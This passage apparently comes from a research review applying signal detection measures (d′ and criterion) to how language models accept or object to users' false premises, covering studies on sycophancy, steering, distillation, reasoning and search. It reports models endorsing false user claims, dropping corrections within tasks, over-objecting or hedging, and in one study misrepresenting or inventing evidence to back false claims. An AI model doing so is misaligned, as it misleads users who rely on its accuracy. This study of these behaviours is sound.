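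The models were much worse at judging how far to move. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated AI share from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI". The models without post-training added 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the right amount. Five of the six post-trained models added 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the right amount. Part of this overreaction occurs because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. The shift also depended on wording. When the sentence named the human share first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

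If models responded in the same way to a stated share of false premises, overreaction would often do less harm than underreaction. The table is for a model with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion that is told, correctly, that 13% of premises are false. Both kinds of error are treated as equally bad.

| Response to the stated rate | Resulting c | Premises misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.7% |
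| 6% of the right shift | 0.08 | 21.0% |
| 51% of the right shift | 0.65 | 13.0% |
| The right shift | 1.27 | 11.0% |
| 1.3 times the right shift | 1.65 | 11.3% |
| 3.9 times the right shift | 4.94 | 13.0% |

The last model never objects, which does little harm at this base rate. But if a model overreacted as much to being told that most premises are false, it would contradict nearly everyone. These multipliers are only a rough guide, because judging authorship is a different task from judging users' claims and many of the models were close to chance at it.

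A prompt can also state the harm of each error, such as that a miss counts 20 times as much as a false objection. A model that followed this exactly would lower its criterion by 2.0 at a d′ of 1.5, and its sensitivity would stay the same. To do so, it would need usable probabilities and would have to apply the penalty at the right strength. Laubrock's results with base rates give some reason to doubt that a model would get the strength right.

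### Instructions against sycophancy

Developers can also instruct a model without giving it any numbers. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction not to go along with the user's view unless it was factually true. They tested three models, each with and without reasoning, on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. The user stated an opinion about the answer, correct in one version of the prompt and wrong in another, and the model had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

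If only an outright contradiction counts as an objection, H is the share of wrong opinions that the model contradicted, and F is the share of right opinions that it contradicted. The table shows three of the six settings.

| Model | Prompt | H | F | d′ | c | "Uncertain" when the user was wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | Opinion only | 56.1% | 25.7% | 0.81 | +0.25 | 2.5% / 3.4% |
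| | With instruction | 63.3% | 31.3% | 0.83 | +0.07 | 3.2% / 4.4% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | Opinion only | 47.4% | 22.6% | 0.69 | +0.41 | 30.5% / 29.3% |
| | With instruction | 47.3% | 16.3% | 0.91 | +0.52 | 36.9% / 38.8% |
| Doubao, no reasoning | Opinion only | 42.1% | 15.5% | 0.82 | +0.61 | 36.3% / 31.8% |
| | With instruction | 37.8% | 10.2% | 0.96 | +0.79 | 50.0% / 47.3% |

For Qwen with reasoning, the instruction moved the criterion and changed little else. The model contradicted users more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.4% when the user was right and rose from 56.1% to 63.3% when the user was wrong, so it hardly depended on the user's opinion anymore. If 13% of users' opinions were wrong, the instruction would lower Qwen's overall accuracy from 69% to 64%. It would raise accuracy only if users were wrong at least 48%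 of the time.

DeepSeek and Doubao responded differently. They endorsed fewer wrong opinions, which is what a sycophancy test measures, but they did not contradict more of them. Instead, they answered "Uncertain" more often, whether the user was right or wrong. In the two-threshold scheme, the band of intermediate replies widened on both sides. Their sensitivity rose somewhat without reasoning but fell slightly with reasoning.

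The increase in uncertainty may not have come from the warning about the user's view, because only the prompt with that warning explained when to answer "Uncertain". A fairer comparison would include that explanation in both prompts.

An instruction can also apply to a single kind of claim. A system prompt might tell a model not to deny reports of events after its training data ends, and to search or say that it can't confirm them. This would have prevented ChatGPT's denial of the attack on Caracas without making the model more likely to accept false claims about yeast or warfarin. But if the model can't search, it will give the same noncommittal reply to a hoax as to real news, so the rule doesn't improve discrimination. Putting today's date in the system prompt does improve discrimination for claims about the date, as turning on search did for Gemini 3.

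### The form of the request

Users can raise a model's threshold by asking it to do a task. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests with false premises, such as one to summarize Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity. (He won it for his work on the photoelectric effect.) They gave eight models each request on its own, and then as part of an ordinary task with background about the user, an output format and an instruction discouraging extra commentary.

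| Model | Corrects the premise alone | Corrects it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The second column of figures probably exaggerates how often this happens with a single request. The researchers tried up to ten wrappings for each premise, and they report a median of one to four needed to suppress a correction, depending on the model. A premise therefore seems to count as uncorrected if any wrapping worked. The wrappings also discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that didn't correct the premise was partly following instructions. Even so, a user who asks for a summary without commentary presumably still wants to know that the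 speech they describe doesn't exist.

These are all hit rates, so they don't show whether the models became more trusting or worse at noticing errors. For GPT-5.1, z(H) fell by 3.07. If the false-objection rate fell along with it and d′ stayed the same, the criterion rose by 3.07. If the false-objection rate did not change, d′ fell by 3.07 and the criterion rose by half as much.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detect the errors but don't report them. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal activations at the false claim were almost identical with and without the task, and the model assigned the claim's words about the same probability. But the words were also the same in both cases, and the analysis includes no true claims for comparison, so this is weak evidence that the model was detecting falsity in particular. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the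 output of the one before, and the same analysis found that the early layers gave the claim only about 0.6 times as much attention when a task surrounded it. The evidence that reaches the decision could therefore be weaker, which would lower d′ too.

Other studies make a large shift in the criterion plausible. In the RPCBench tests of flawed recommendation requests, models often noticed a fault in the request while reasoning but left it out of their answer. In *Pander Score*, models went along with the user's beliefs much more in tasks that assumed a claim than in conversations about it.

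Telling the models to check facts did little to restore the corrections they failed to make when a false premise appeared within a task. On 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected alone but not within a task, the instruction restored 20.5% of the corrections. Llama-3.1-8B already corrected 39.6% of these premises within the task, and its rate fell to 38.1% with the instruction. A developer who tests only direct questions about a claim could therefore choose a threshold for correcting users that suits those questions but is much too high for everyday work.

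### A premise that keeps coming back

Earlier turns in a conversation can matter as well as the latest request. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in ten-turn conversations about 1,080 pictures. The user described an object correctly for three turns, then used the same wrong description for the other seven, for example by calling a train a bus.

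On average across models and the seven turns, the models corrected 56% of mistakes about an object's identity, 41% about a visible property such as color, and 15% about location. They objected to only about 1% of the correct descriptions. Pooling the models gives a rough d′ of 2.4 for identity, 2.1 for properties and 1.3 for location. The value of c rises from about +1.1 for identity to +1.7 for location, although the threshold is the same. The gap between identity and properties may come from the researchers' choice of words, since it did not persist with other substitutions.

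The high threshold is often reasonable in this test. If someone calls a train a bus and asks whether it is at a station, the answer is the same. If the picture has only one bicycle, a mistake about its location may matter even less. A model can also correct a mistake and still help. Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that one animal was a dog, not a cat, then answered the question about its mouth.

Some models corrected the premise about equally often on every turn, while others did so noticeably less after the first. A model that has already said the bus is a train has little reason to say it six more times, so this drop isn't good evidence that repetition made these models more willing to accept the premise. The test also measures false objections only in the first three turns, before the user has made a mistake. It therefore can't show whether a model objects to true descriptions more often after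 catching a false one, which leaves open how c and d′ change during a conversation.

None of these results show models becoming more willing to object as a user keeps building on a doubtful belief, though the simulations by Chandra and colleagues gave a reason for them to do so.

### Steering against agreement

*Steering* changes a model's behavior without retraining it. Researchers record the model's activations while it behaves in two different ways, subtract the average for one behavior from the average for the other, and add some multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates a reply. If the two behaviors are agreeing and disagreeing, changing the multiple should move the criterion.

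Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built such a dial for Llama-3-8B and tested it with both sides of 25 topics. In separate conversations, a user said that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, or that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Before steering, the model agreed with both sides of seven topics, averaging 93% agreement. Steering cut that agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with well-established facts by 20%, from about 90% to 72%, so the model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round.

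For the well-established facts, this raises the false-objection rate from about 10% to 28%. The model already rejected nearly all the false versions, so its hit rate could hardly rise, which makes it hard to tell whether d′ fell or only c moved.

Changing the prompt worked better than steering. The original prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. When Buchan used a neutral prompt instead, without steering, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%, and the model still confirmed all the well-established facts. Adding steering to the neutral prompt lowered agreement with those facts to 70%.

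#### Whether sycophantic agreement has its own dial

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* seems to contradict this result. It compares a model's activations when the model agrees with a false claim despite knowing the correct answer and when it agrees with a true claim. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers and changed no other measured behavior by more than about 1 point.

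Both studies found that models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. Buchan's steering direction overlapped about equally with both kinds, which is unsurprising because it came from comparing all agreement with all disagreement. The other study compared each kind of agreement with everything else, including the other kind. The layer could also matter, since Buchan steered at layer 8, where the other study found the two kinds hard to separate. But the layer can't be the whole explanation, because Buchan's steering at layer 16 also reduced support for true facts.

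The evidence that separate mechanisms control agreement with true and false claims is weaker than it looks. The main experiment in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used only facts the model knew, so before steering it agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering such a model toward agreement can only add agreement with false claims, and steering it away can only remove agreement with true ones. Moving a single threshold would produce the same seemingly selective effects.

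A harder test used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Before steering, 49.8% of replies agreed with misinformation from the user, so the rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. Steering changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement, but genuine agreement made up only 6.2% of replies and so had little room to fall.

The studies therefore conflict more over what steering can do with models' representations than over what models represent. A better test would start with a model that often accepts false claims and sometimes disputes true ones, steer it away from sycophantic agreement, and check whether it accepts as many true claims as before.

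#### Steering toward correction

Chen and colleagues used steering to restore corrections that a model made when a request stood alone but not when the same request was part of a task. They took the steering direction from the difference between these two cases. On the 134 premises where the task had suppressed the correction, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 58% with steering, compared with 20.5% when instructed to check facts and none without either. But steering also lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 78% to 61%. The researchers don't report how often the steered model objected to true premises, so it may also have disputed many of those.

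*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found that one direction in a model's activations separates impossible mathematics and coding questions from sound ones quite well, even though models often answer the impossible ones as if nothing were wrong. Steering along this direction could make models more or less likely to treat questions as impossible. In Mistral-7B, the strongest push toward "impossible" made the model treat as faulty about 35% of the sound coding questions it had previously answered. Adding the same push to every question moved the model's threshold for treating a question as faulty, but didn't make better use of the evidence in its activations.

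### FLIPACT

The tool-use study by Dong and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to move a criterion and check sensitivity at the same time. In their test, FLIPACT, the model is asked whether using a certain tool would be wise in a physical situation. "Yes" means that the model should act, so the criterion reflects reluctance to act instead of reluctance to object.

Measured values of c depend on the test items, so the researchers built a scale with a fixed zero. Each situation has a state v, which measures how far something is from normal and in which direction, and each tool changes the state by some amount m. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool would bring things:

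ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is "yes" when ΔU is above zero. For example, a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one. The answer changes with the room, even though the facts about the tools stay the same.

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)])

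The slope, a, measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the score at which the model says "yes" half the time, and a positive τ means the model is reluctant to act. Most models responded to the sign of ΔU but not to its size, so τ is a better guide to the direction of a model's bias than to its exact strength.

The team fitted the curve to 44 open models on 1,880 questions. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, and it agreed with d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The team could determine the criterion well for 21 models answering without reasoning, and it was positive for 18 of them. Size did not set the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

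#### Steering and distillation

Dong and colleagues first steered five models toward "yes" and tested them on When2Call, a benchmark of when to call an external tool. This moved the criterion, c, toward calling the tool in all five models, though only slightly in some. Mistral-Small's c moved the most, from +0.39 to −0.13. Its tool calls rose from 37% to 55% of cases, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points. These results are little evidence of whether steering changes sensitivity, d′, because the researchers chose a steering strength for each model that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

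They then made the change permanent through *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. They trained each of four models to imitate a steered copy of itself on half of the FLIPACT questions. The table shows the results on the other half, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Sensitivity, a | Criterion, τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
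| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

No change in sensitivity was statistically significant, but this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. A stricter test confirmed that any change was small (within 0.12) for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Imitating a copy steered in a random direction moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Qwen3-8B overshot, ending up almost as biased toward acting as it had been against it.

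The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, which covered tasks such as calling tools, asking for missing information and planning. The criterion, c, moved toward acting in every training run for all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. Discrimination changed by less than 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on the five benchmarks where they could measure it without relying on a threshold.

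Part of this shift is a stronger preference for the word "yes". When the team reversed the questions, so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift on FLIPACT reversed too. To see what else had changed, they trained two of the models to imitate copies that only favored "yes", then compared this training with the original method on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. The original method moved the criterion further in both models, although in Qwen3-8B the preference for "yes" alone produced half to three quarters of the effect. A developer who used this method to change how a model treats users' claims would need to check that the model had become more likely to object, and not just more likely to say the word "no".

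#### Why the starting point matters

On benchmarks where a model had been too reluctant to act, the shift raised its balanced accuracy by up to 6 points. This measure gives equal weight to cases where the model should act and cases where it should not. Models that were already too ready to act mostly lost up to 4 points or showed no clear change. Mistral lost about 10 points on When2Tool, where it already acted in nearly every case that called for it, so the shift could only add mistakes.

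The same pattern appeared with steering. On five benchmarks, steering the five models toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. Choosing the direction and strength of steering with 50 labeled examples from each benchmark lowered it in only one pair. Where the benchmark had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's log-odds worked as well as steering.

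For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to label a small sample of real messages and check whether the model objects too often or too rarely before changing anything. Fifty messages may be too few, because only six or seven would have a false premise at a base rate of 13%. The developer would also need to weight the errors by the real base rate and the harm they cause.

Dong and colleagues also trained the same four models on correct answers instead of steered copies. This raised accuracy on new FLIPACT questions by 17 to 24 points, increased sensitivity in every model, and brought the criterion close to zero. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size.

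## Telling true premises from false ones more accurately

Because the bell curves for true and false premises overlap, moving the criterion reduces either misses or false objections but increases the other. If the curves move further apart, a model can make fewer errors of both kinds. The table shows this effect at a 13% base rate when the model uses the best criterion and both errors are equally bad.

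| d′ | Best criterion, c* | Misses per 1,000 messages | False objections per 1,000 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 120 | 7 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 62 | 22 | 85 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 25 | 14 | 39 |

Misses fall with each increase in d′. False objections rise at first, because a model with a d′ of 1 does best by hardly ever objecting, but at a d′ of 2 it does better by objecting more often. A developer who wanted both kinds of error to fall right away could set c to 1.5 at a d′ of 2, which gives 90 misses and 5 false objections.

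Independent evidence raises d′. If one source alone gives a d′ of d₁ and another gives d₂, a model that weighs them properly reaches √(d₁² + d₂²). For example, memory with a d′ of 1.5 and a search with a d′ of 2 combine to give 2.5, which cuts errors from 110 per 1,000 with memory alone to 60. A page that repeats what the model learned in training adds nothing. Giving a worthless source the same weight as memory lowers d′ from 1.5 to about 1.1.

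### Room to reason

A model can also make better use of the evidence it already has by working through a question before replying. *Room to Reconsider* asked small open models multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers before they wrote any reasoning. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving a final answer.

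The user disputed every answer, so the challenge was true only when the model's answer was wrong. Keeping the answer counts as objecting to the challenge, so H is the share of right answers the model kept, and F is the share of wrong answers it kept. The paper reports only how many wrong answers became right. Others may have changed to another wrong option, so the values of F below are upper limits and those of d′ are lower limits. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

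| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | H | F, at most | d′, at least | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 92% | 88% | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 86% | 57% | 0.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 87% | 78% | 0.3 | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 87% | 57% | 1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 96% | 79% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 96% | 50% | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 83% | 73% | 0.4 | +1.2 |
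| | 1,024 | 80% | 66% | 0.4 | +2.2 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models kept nearly as many right answers and abandoned many more wrong ones. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more likely to give way overall. OLMo barely improved. Qwen3-4B's gain on MMLU would disappear only if about a fifth of its wrong answers had changed to another wrong option in the short replies and hardly any had in the long ones.

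The challenge carried no information because it followed every answer. The long reply was the model's first chance to work the problem out, and it might have done as well if allowed to reason from the start.

Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Accuracy rises only if the model's first accuracy is below

correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate)

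where the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right and the abandonment rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. For OLMo on ARC this limit was 74.2%. The model started at 76.6%, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though a fall that small could be chance.

### Reasoning models and users' presuppositions

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests, ranging from neutral questions to demands for a report confirming the claim. They ran six models both with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. One of the six, GPT-OSS 20B, also labeled each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral.

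H is the share of false claims the model disagreed with. F is uncertain because the accuracy figures don't separate neutral replies to true claims from objections to them. Counting all the neutral replies as objections gives the lowest possible d′. The arrows show the change when reasoning is turned on.

| Model | Objects to false claims (H) | Agrees with true claims | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
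| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 64% → 75% | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% → 66% | 80% → 77% | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% → 68% | 74% → 74% | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% | 1.1 → 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 87% → 86% | 1.6 → 1.7 |

Reasoning raised the hit rate in every model, but in four of the six the lower limit on d′ rose by only about 0.1. Qwen 3 8B seems mostly to have become more skeptical, since it objected to more false claims and endorsed fewer true ones. GPT-OSS and Gemini Flash seem much better at telling true claims from false ones. But models gave fewer neutral replies when they reasoned, so part of that gain may come from taking a side more often.

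The wording of the request mattered more than reasoning did. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to 83% of false claims when the user asked a neutral question and to 45% when the user demanded a report. Its agreement with true claims also rose from 80% to 94%, so the drop in objections came largely from a higher threshold for objecting. Reasoning raised the 45% only to 59%.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two of the models supported a false claim after reasoning. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning. In 43% it presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it, and in about 12% it made evidence up. A model that reasons this way only collects support for what the user asked it to say, so its reasoning adds no independent evidence.

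Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, also found that the benefit of step-by-step reasoning varies by model. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reasoning reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned from 38% to 8%, but raised it from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used only wrong suggestions, so it did not measure how often models reject correct ones.

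### Reasoning models as judges of honesty

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, measured both kinds of error. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, and used three prompts to ask whether each writer was lying, for a total of 4,800 judgments. Calling a review deceptive counts as an objection. The table shows d′ and c, averaged over the three prompts, for the study's three main pairs of models.

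| Developer | Model | Reasoning | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| | GPT-4.1 | No | 1.1 | +1.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| | V3 | No | 0.1 | +0.1 |

The OpenAI pair most clearly shows how a criterion shift can look like better judgment. With the neutral prompt, o3 classified 67% of the reviews correctly and GPT-4.1 54.5%. But GPT-4.1 told deceptive reviews from honest ones about as well as o3 did, and scored lower because it rarely called a review deceptive. Its d′ is imprecise, because it wrongly accused only one to three honest writers per prompt. Across all three pairs, the reasoning models averaged a d′ (discrimination) of 0.8 and a c (bias toward trust) of +0.3, compared with 0.6 and +0.7 for the other models. Discrimination may have improved a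 little, but the larger change was an increase in suspicion, although in DeepSeek's pair the reasoning model was more trusting.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are still more inclined than people to call statements true. Their figures support this only for the neutral prompt, where the reasoning models called 72% of reviews truthful and people 64%. When the prompt stated that half were deceptive, the figures were 57% and 59%. The human figures come from an earlier study that also used other kinds of statements. They imply a d′ of only about 0.1, which means people barely distinguished true statements from false ones and are a weak standard for comparison.

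Reasoning can therefore help, but a higher hit rate after reasoning is only weak evidence that it helped. The better results come from problems the model can work out. Training can also help a model tell true premises from false ones. SMART, for example, increased resistance to false claims while mostly preserving acceptance of correct hints.

### A briefing on how misinformation persuades

Even when a model has no facts about a recent claim, the way the claim is written may be evidence of whether it is true. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify persuasion strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They summarized which strategies are common and which tend to occur together, and added a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim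 false.

The first test of the briefing used GPT-4o-mini. The model played 50 different American adults and rated how believable 40 true and 240 false claims were, on a scale from 1 to 7. All the claims were about events after the model's training data ended.

| Briefing | Average gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
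| Strategies only | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false ones from 3.25 to 2.63, so it did not make the model generally distrustful. Because a wider gap could just mean that the model used more of the scale, Guo and colleagues also report the chance that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one, which rose from 68% to about 81%. Under the equal-spread model, d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.3. Adding the reminder to the strategies widened the gap but did not change this ranking measure.

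A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved only with the reminder. On claims it reported having no factual knowledge about, the strategies alone lowered its belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 without lowering its belief in false ones. With the reminder, the gap between its belief in true claims and its belief in false ones grew from 0.88 to 1.96.

GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. This raises a serious doubt about the result, because the briefed models may have learned to distinguish AI-written text from news reports. That would not help them recognize a false claim written by a person, such as a baker who has misunderstood yeast. A fairer test would include true claims written by GPT-4o and false ones written by people.

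Guo and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 749 American adults. Average belief in true claims was almost identical under every briefing (5.08 to 5.09), which is good evidence that the briefing did not make people cynical. The evidence that it improved their judgment is weaker. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics and close to zero on the rest, but participants reported their familiarity after the briefing. The dropout rate was also higher in the strategy groups (15%, against 8% in the others).

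### When searching helps

For facts that have changed since training, search can raise sensitivity far more than any of these methods. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that changed after February 2026, such as which club a player belongs to, and asked models whether the current or the outdated version was accurate. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. Excluding cases where it declined to judge, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 56% to 97.5% with its own web search. If its errors were split evenly between true and outdated claims, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 3.9.

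The remaining errors often occurred when a model relied on the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal after one search, without opening a page, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. In tests where every model had the same results to choose from, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Part of that difference could come from the kinds of questions that led models to open pages. But when the researchers put the right page in the prompt, the number of outdated claims Gemma-4-31B endorsed fell from 14 of 50 to none.

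In Wang and colleagues' study, search hardly improved Gemini's verdicts on single cancer premises. One likely reason is that a medical premise may require judging several sources, whereas one sentence on a player's page is enough to establish which club they play for.

### When more passages hurt

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions with false premises, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and on similar questions that were sound. Search raised accuracy on the sound questions from 51% to 65%. But the share of false-premise questions that models declined to answer, or answered with doubts, fell from 70% to 61%. More than half of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 83% to 34%. The average for the other eight fell by about 4 points, though two of them improved.

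On unanswerable questions of all kinds, models declined to answer only 16% to 20% of the time when every relevant passage seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when every one indicated that there was none. Passages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results. Few people write that tigers don't lay eggs, so a search will mostly return pages about tigers and pages about eggs. A model that treats each of these pages as some support for the premise that tigers lay eggs becomes more confident in it the more it reads.

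Searching further does not help if the model fails to use what it has found. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked 293 claims with a system that could answer "not enough information". In a version where evidence was easy to find, a single search supplied all of it for 226 of 228 claims. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the evidence was complete for 33 of them. The model itself gave that answer in 15 of the 33 cases, and automatic rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. More elaborate searching used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

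### When a search finds nothing

Finding no support for a claim is different from finding evidence against it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from a sample of them. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left the other 30.5% unsettled. A checker that treated unsupported claims as false would reject about 25 unsettled claims for every one that Wikipedia contradicted. Some of the unsettled claims are surely false, but checking them against Wikipedia can't identify which ones.

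Bayes' rule determines how much a search that finds no support should count against a claim. Let s be the chance that a search would find support if the claim were true, and assume for simplicity that a search never finds support for a false claim. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1/(1 − s). The table starts from a 13% chance that the claim is false.

| Chance of finding support for a true claim, s | Chance that the claim is false after finding nothing |
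|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 94% |

Finding no record of a claim is therefore evidence against it only to the extent that a true claim would have left a record where the model looked. The chance of such a record, s, is zero for the contents of a user's cupboard and will remain zero. For the capture of a president, s is zero in a model's memory if the training data ended before the event, small in a web search a few minutes after it, and close to 100% two days later. An old page naming someone else as president is no evidence against a change after the page's date. Luna made the same mistake about PayPal by treating old information as evidence against a later change.

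When a model can't confirm a very recent report, it should say so and give advice that is safe whether or not the report is true. It should search again later if it can, because still finding nothing becomes stronger evidence against the report as s rises. A checker also needs a separate verdict for "not enough information". After that verdict, the decision depends again on how often claims of that kind are false and how much harm each error would do.

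### Whether better discrimination makes the criterion unnecessary

One could object that work on the criterion will only be needed temporarily. If models keep getting better at recognizing false premises, the curves will stop overlapping and almost any criterion will work.

Telling true premises from false ones more accurately reduces the number of errors a badly placed criterion adds, but doesn't eliminate them. At a base rate of 13%, a model with a d′ of 1 makes 309 errors per 1,000 messages with a neutral criterion and 127 with the best one. At a d′ of 4, the figures are 23 and 14. The neutral criterion then adds only 9 errors instead of 182, but the total is still over 60% higher than necessary.

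But d′ does not rise equally for all claims. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 messages, a model reaches a d′ of 3 on 900 and has no evidence about the premise in the other 100. At the same base rate, it makes about 35 errors on the 900. Accepting every premise in the other 100 adds 13 misses, while objecting to all of them adds 87 false objections. The choice of criterion for those 100 messages thus changes the total from 48 errors to 122. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false objection, objecting to all 100 is less harmful, and no improvement on the other 900 changes that.

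Models will still be unable to check many of these claims. When a parent writes that their child has just swallowed some tablets, a model can't verify this. The model should treat the claim as true and tell the parent to call poison control, because a needless call does far less harm than a delay.
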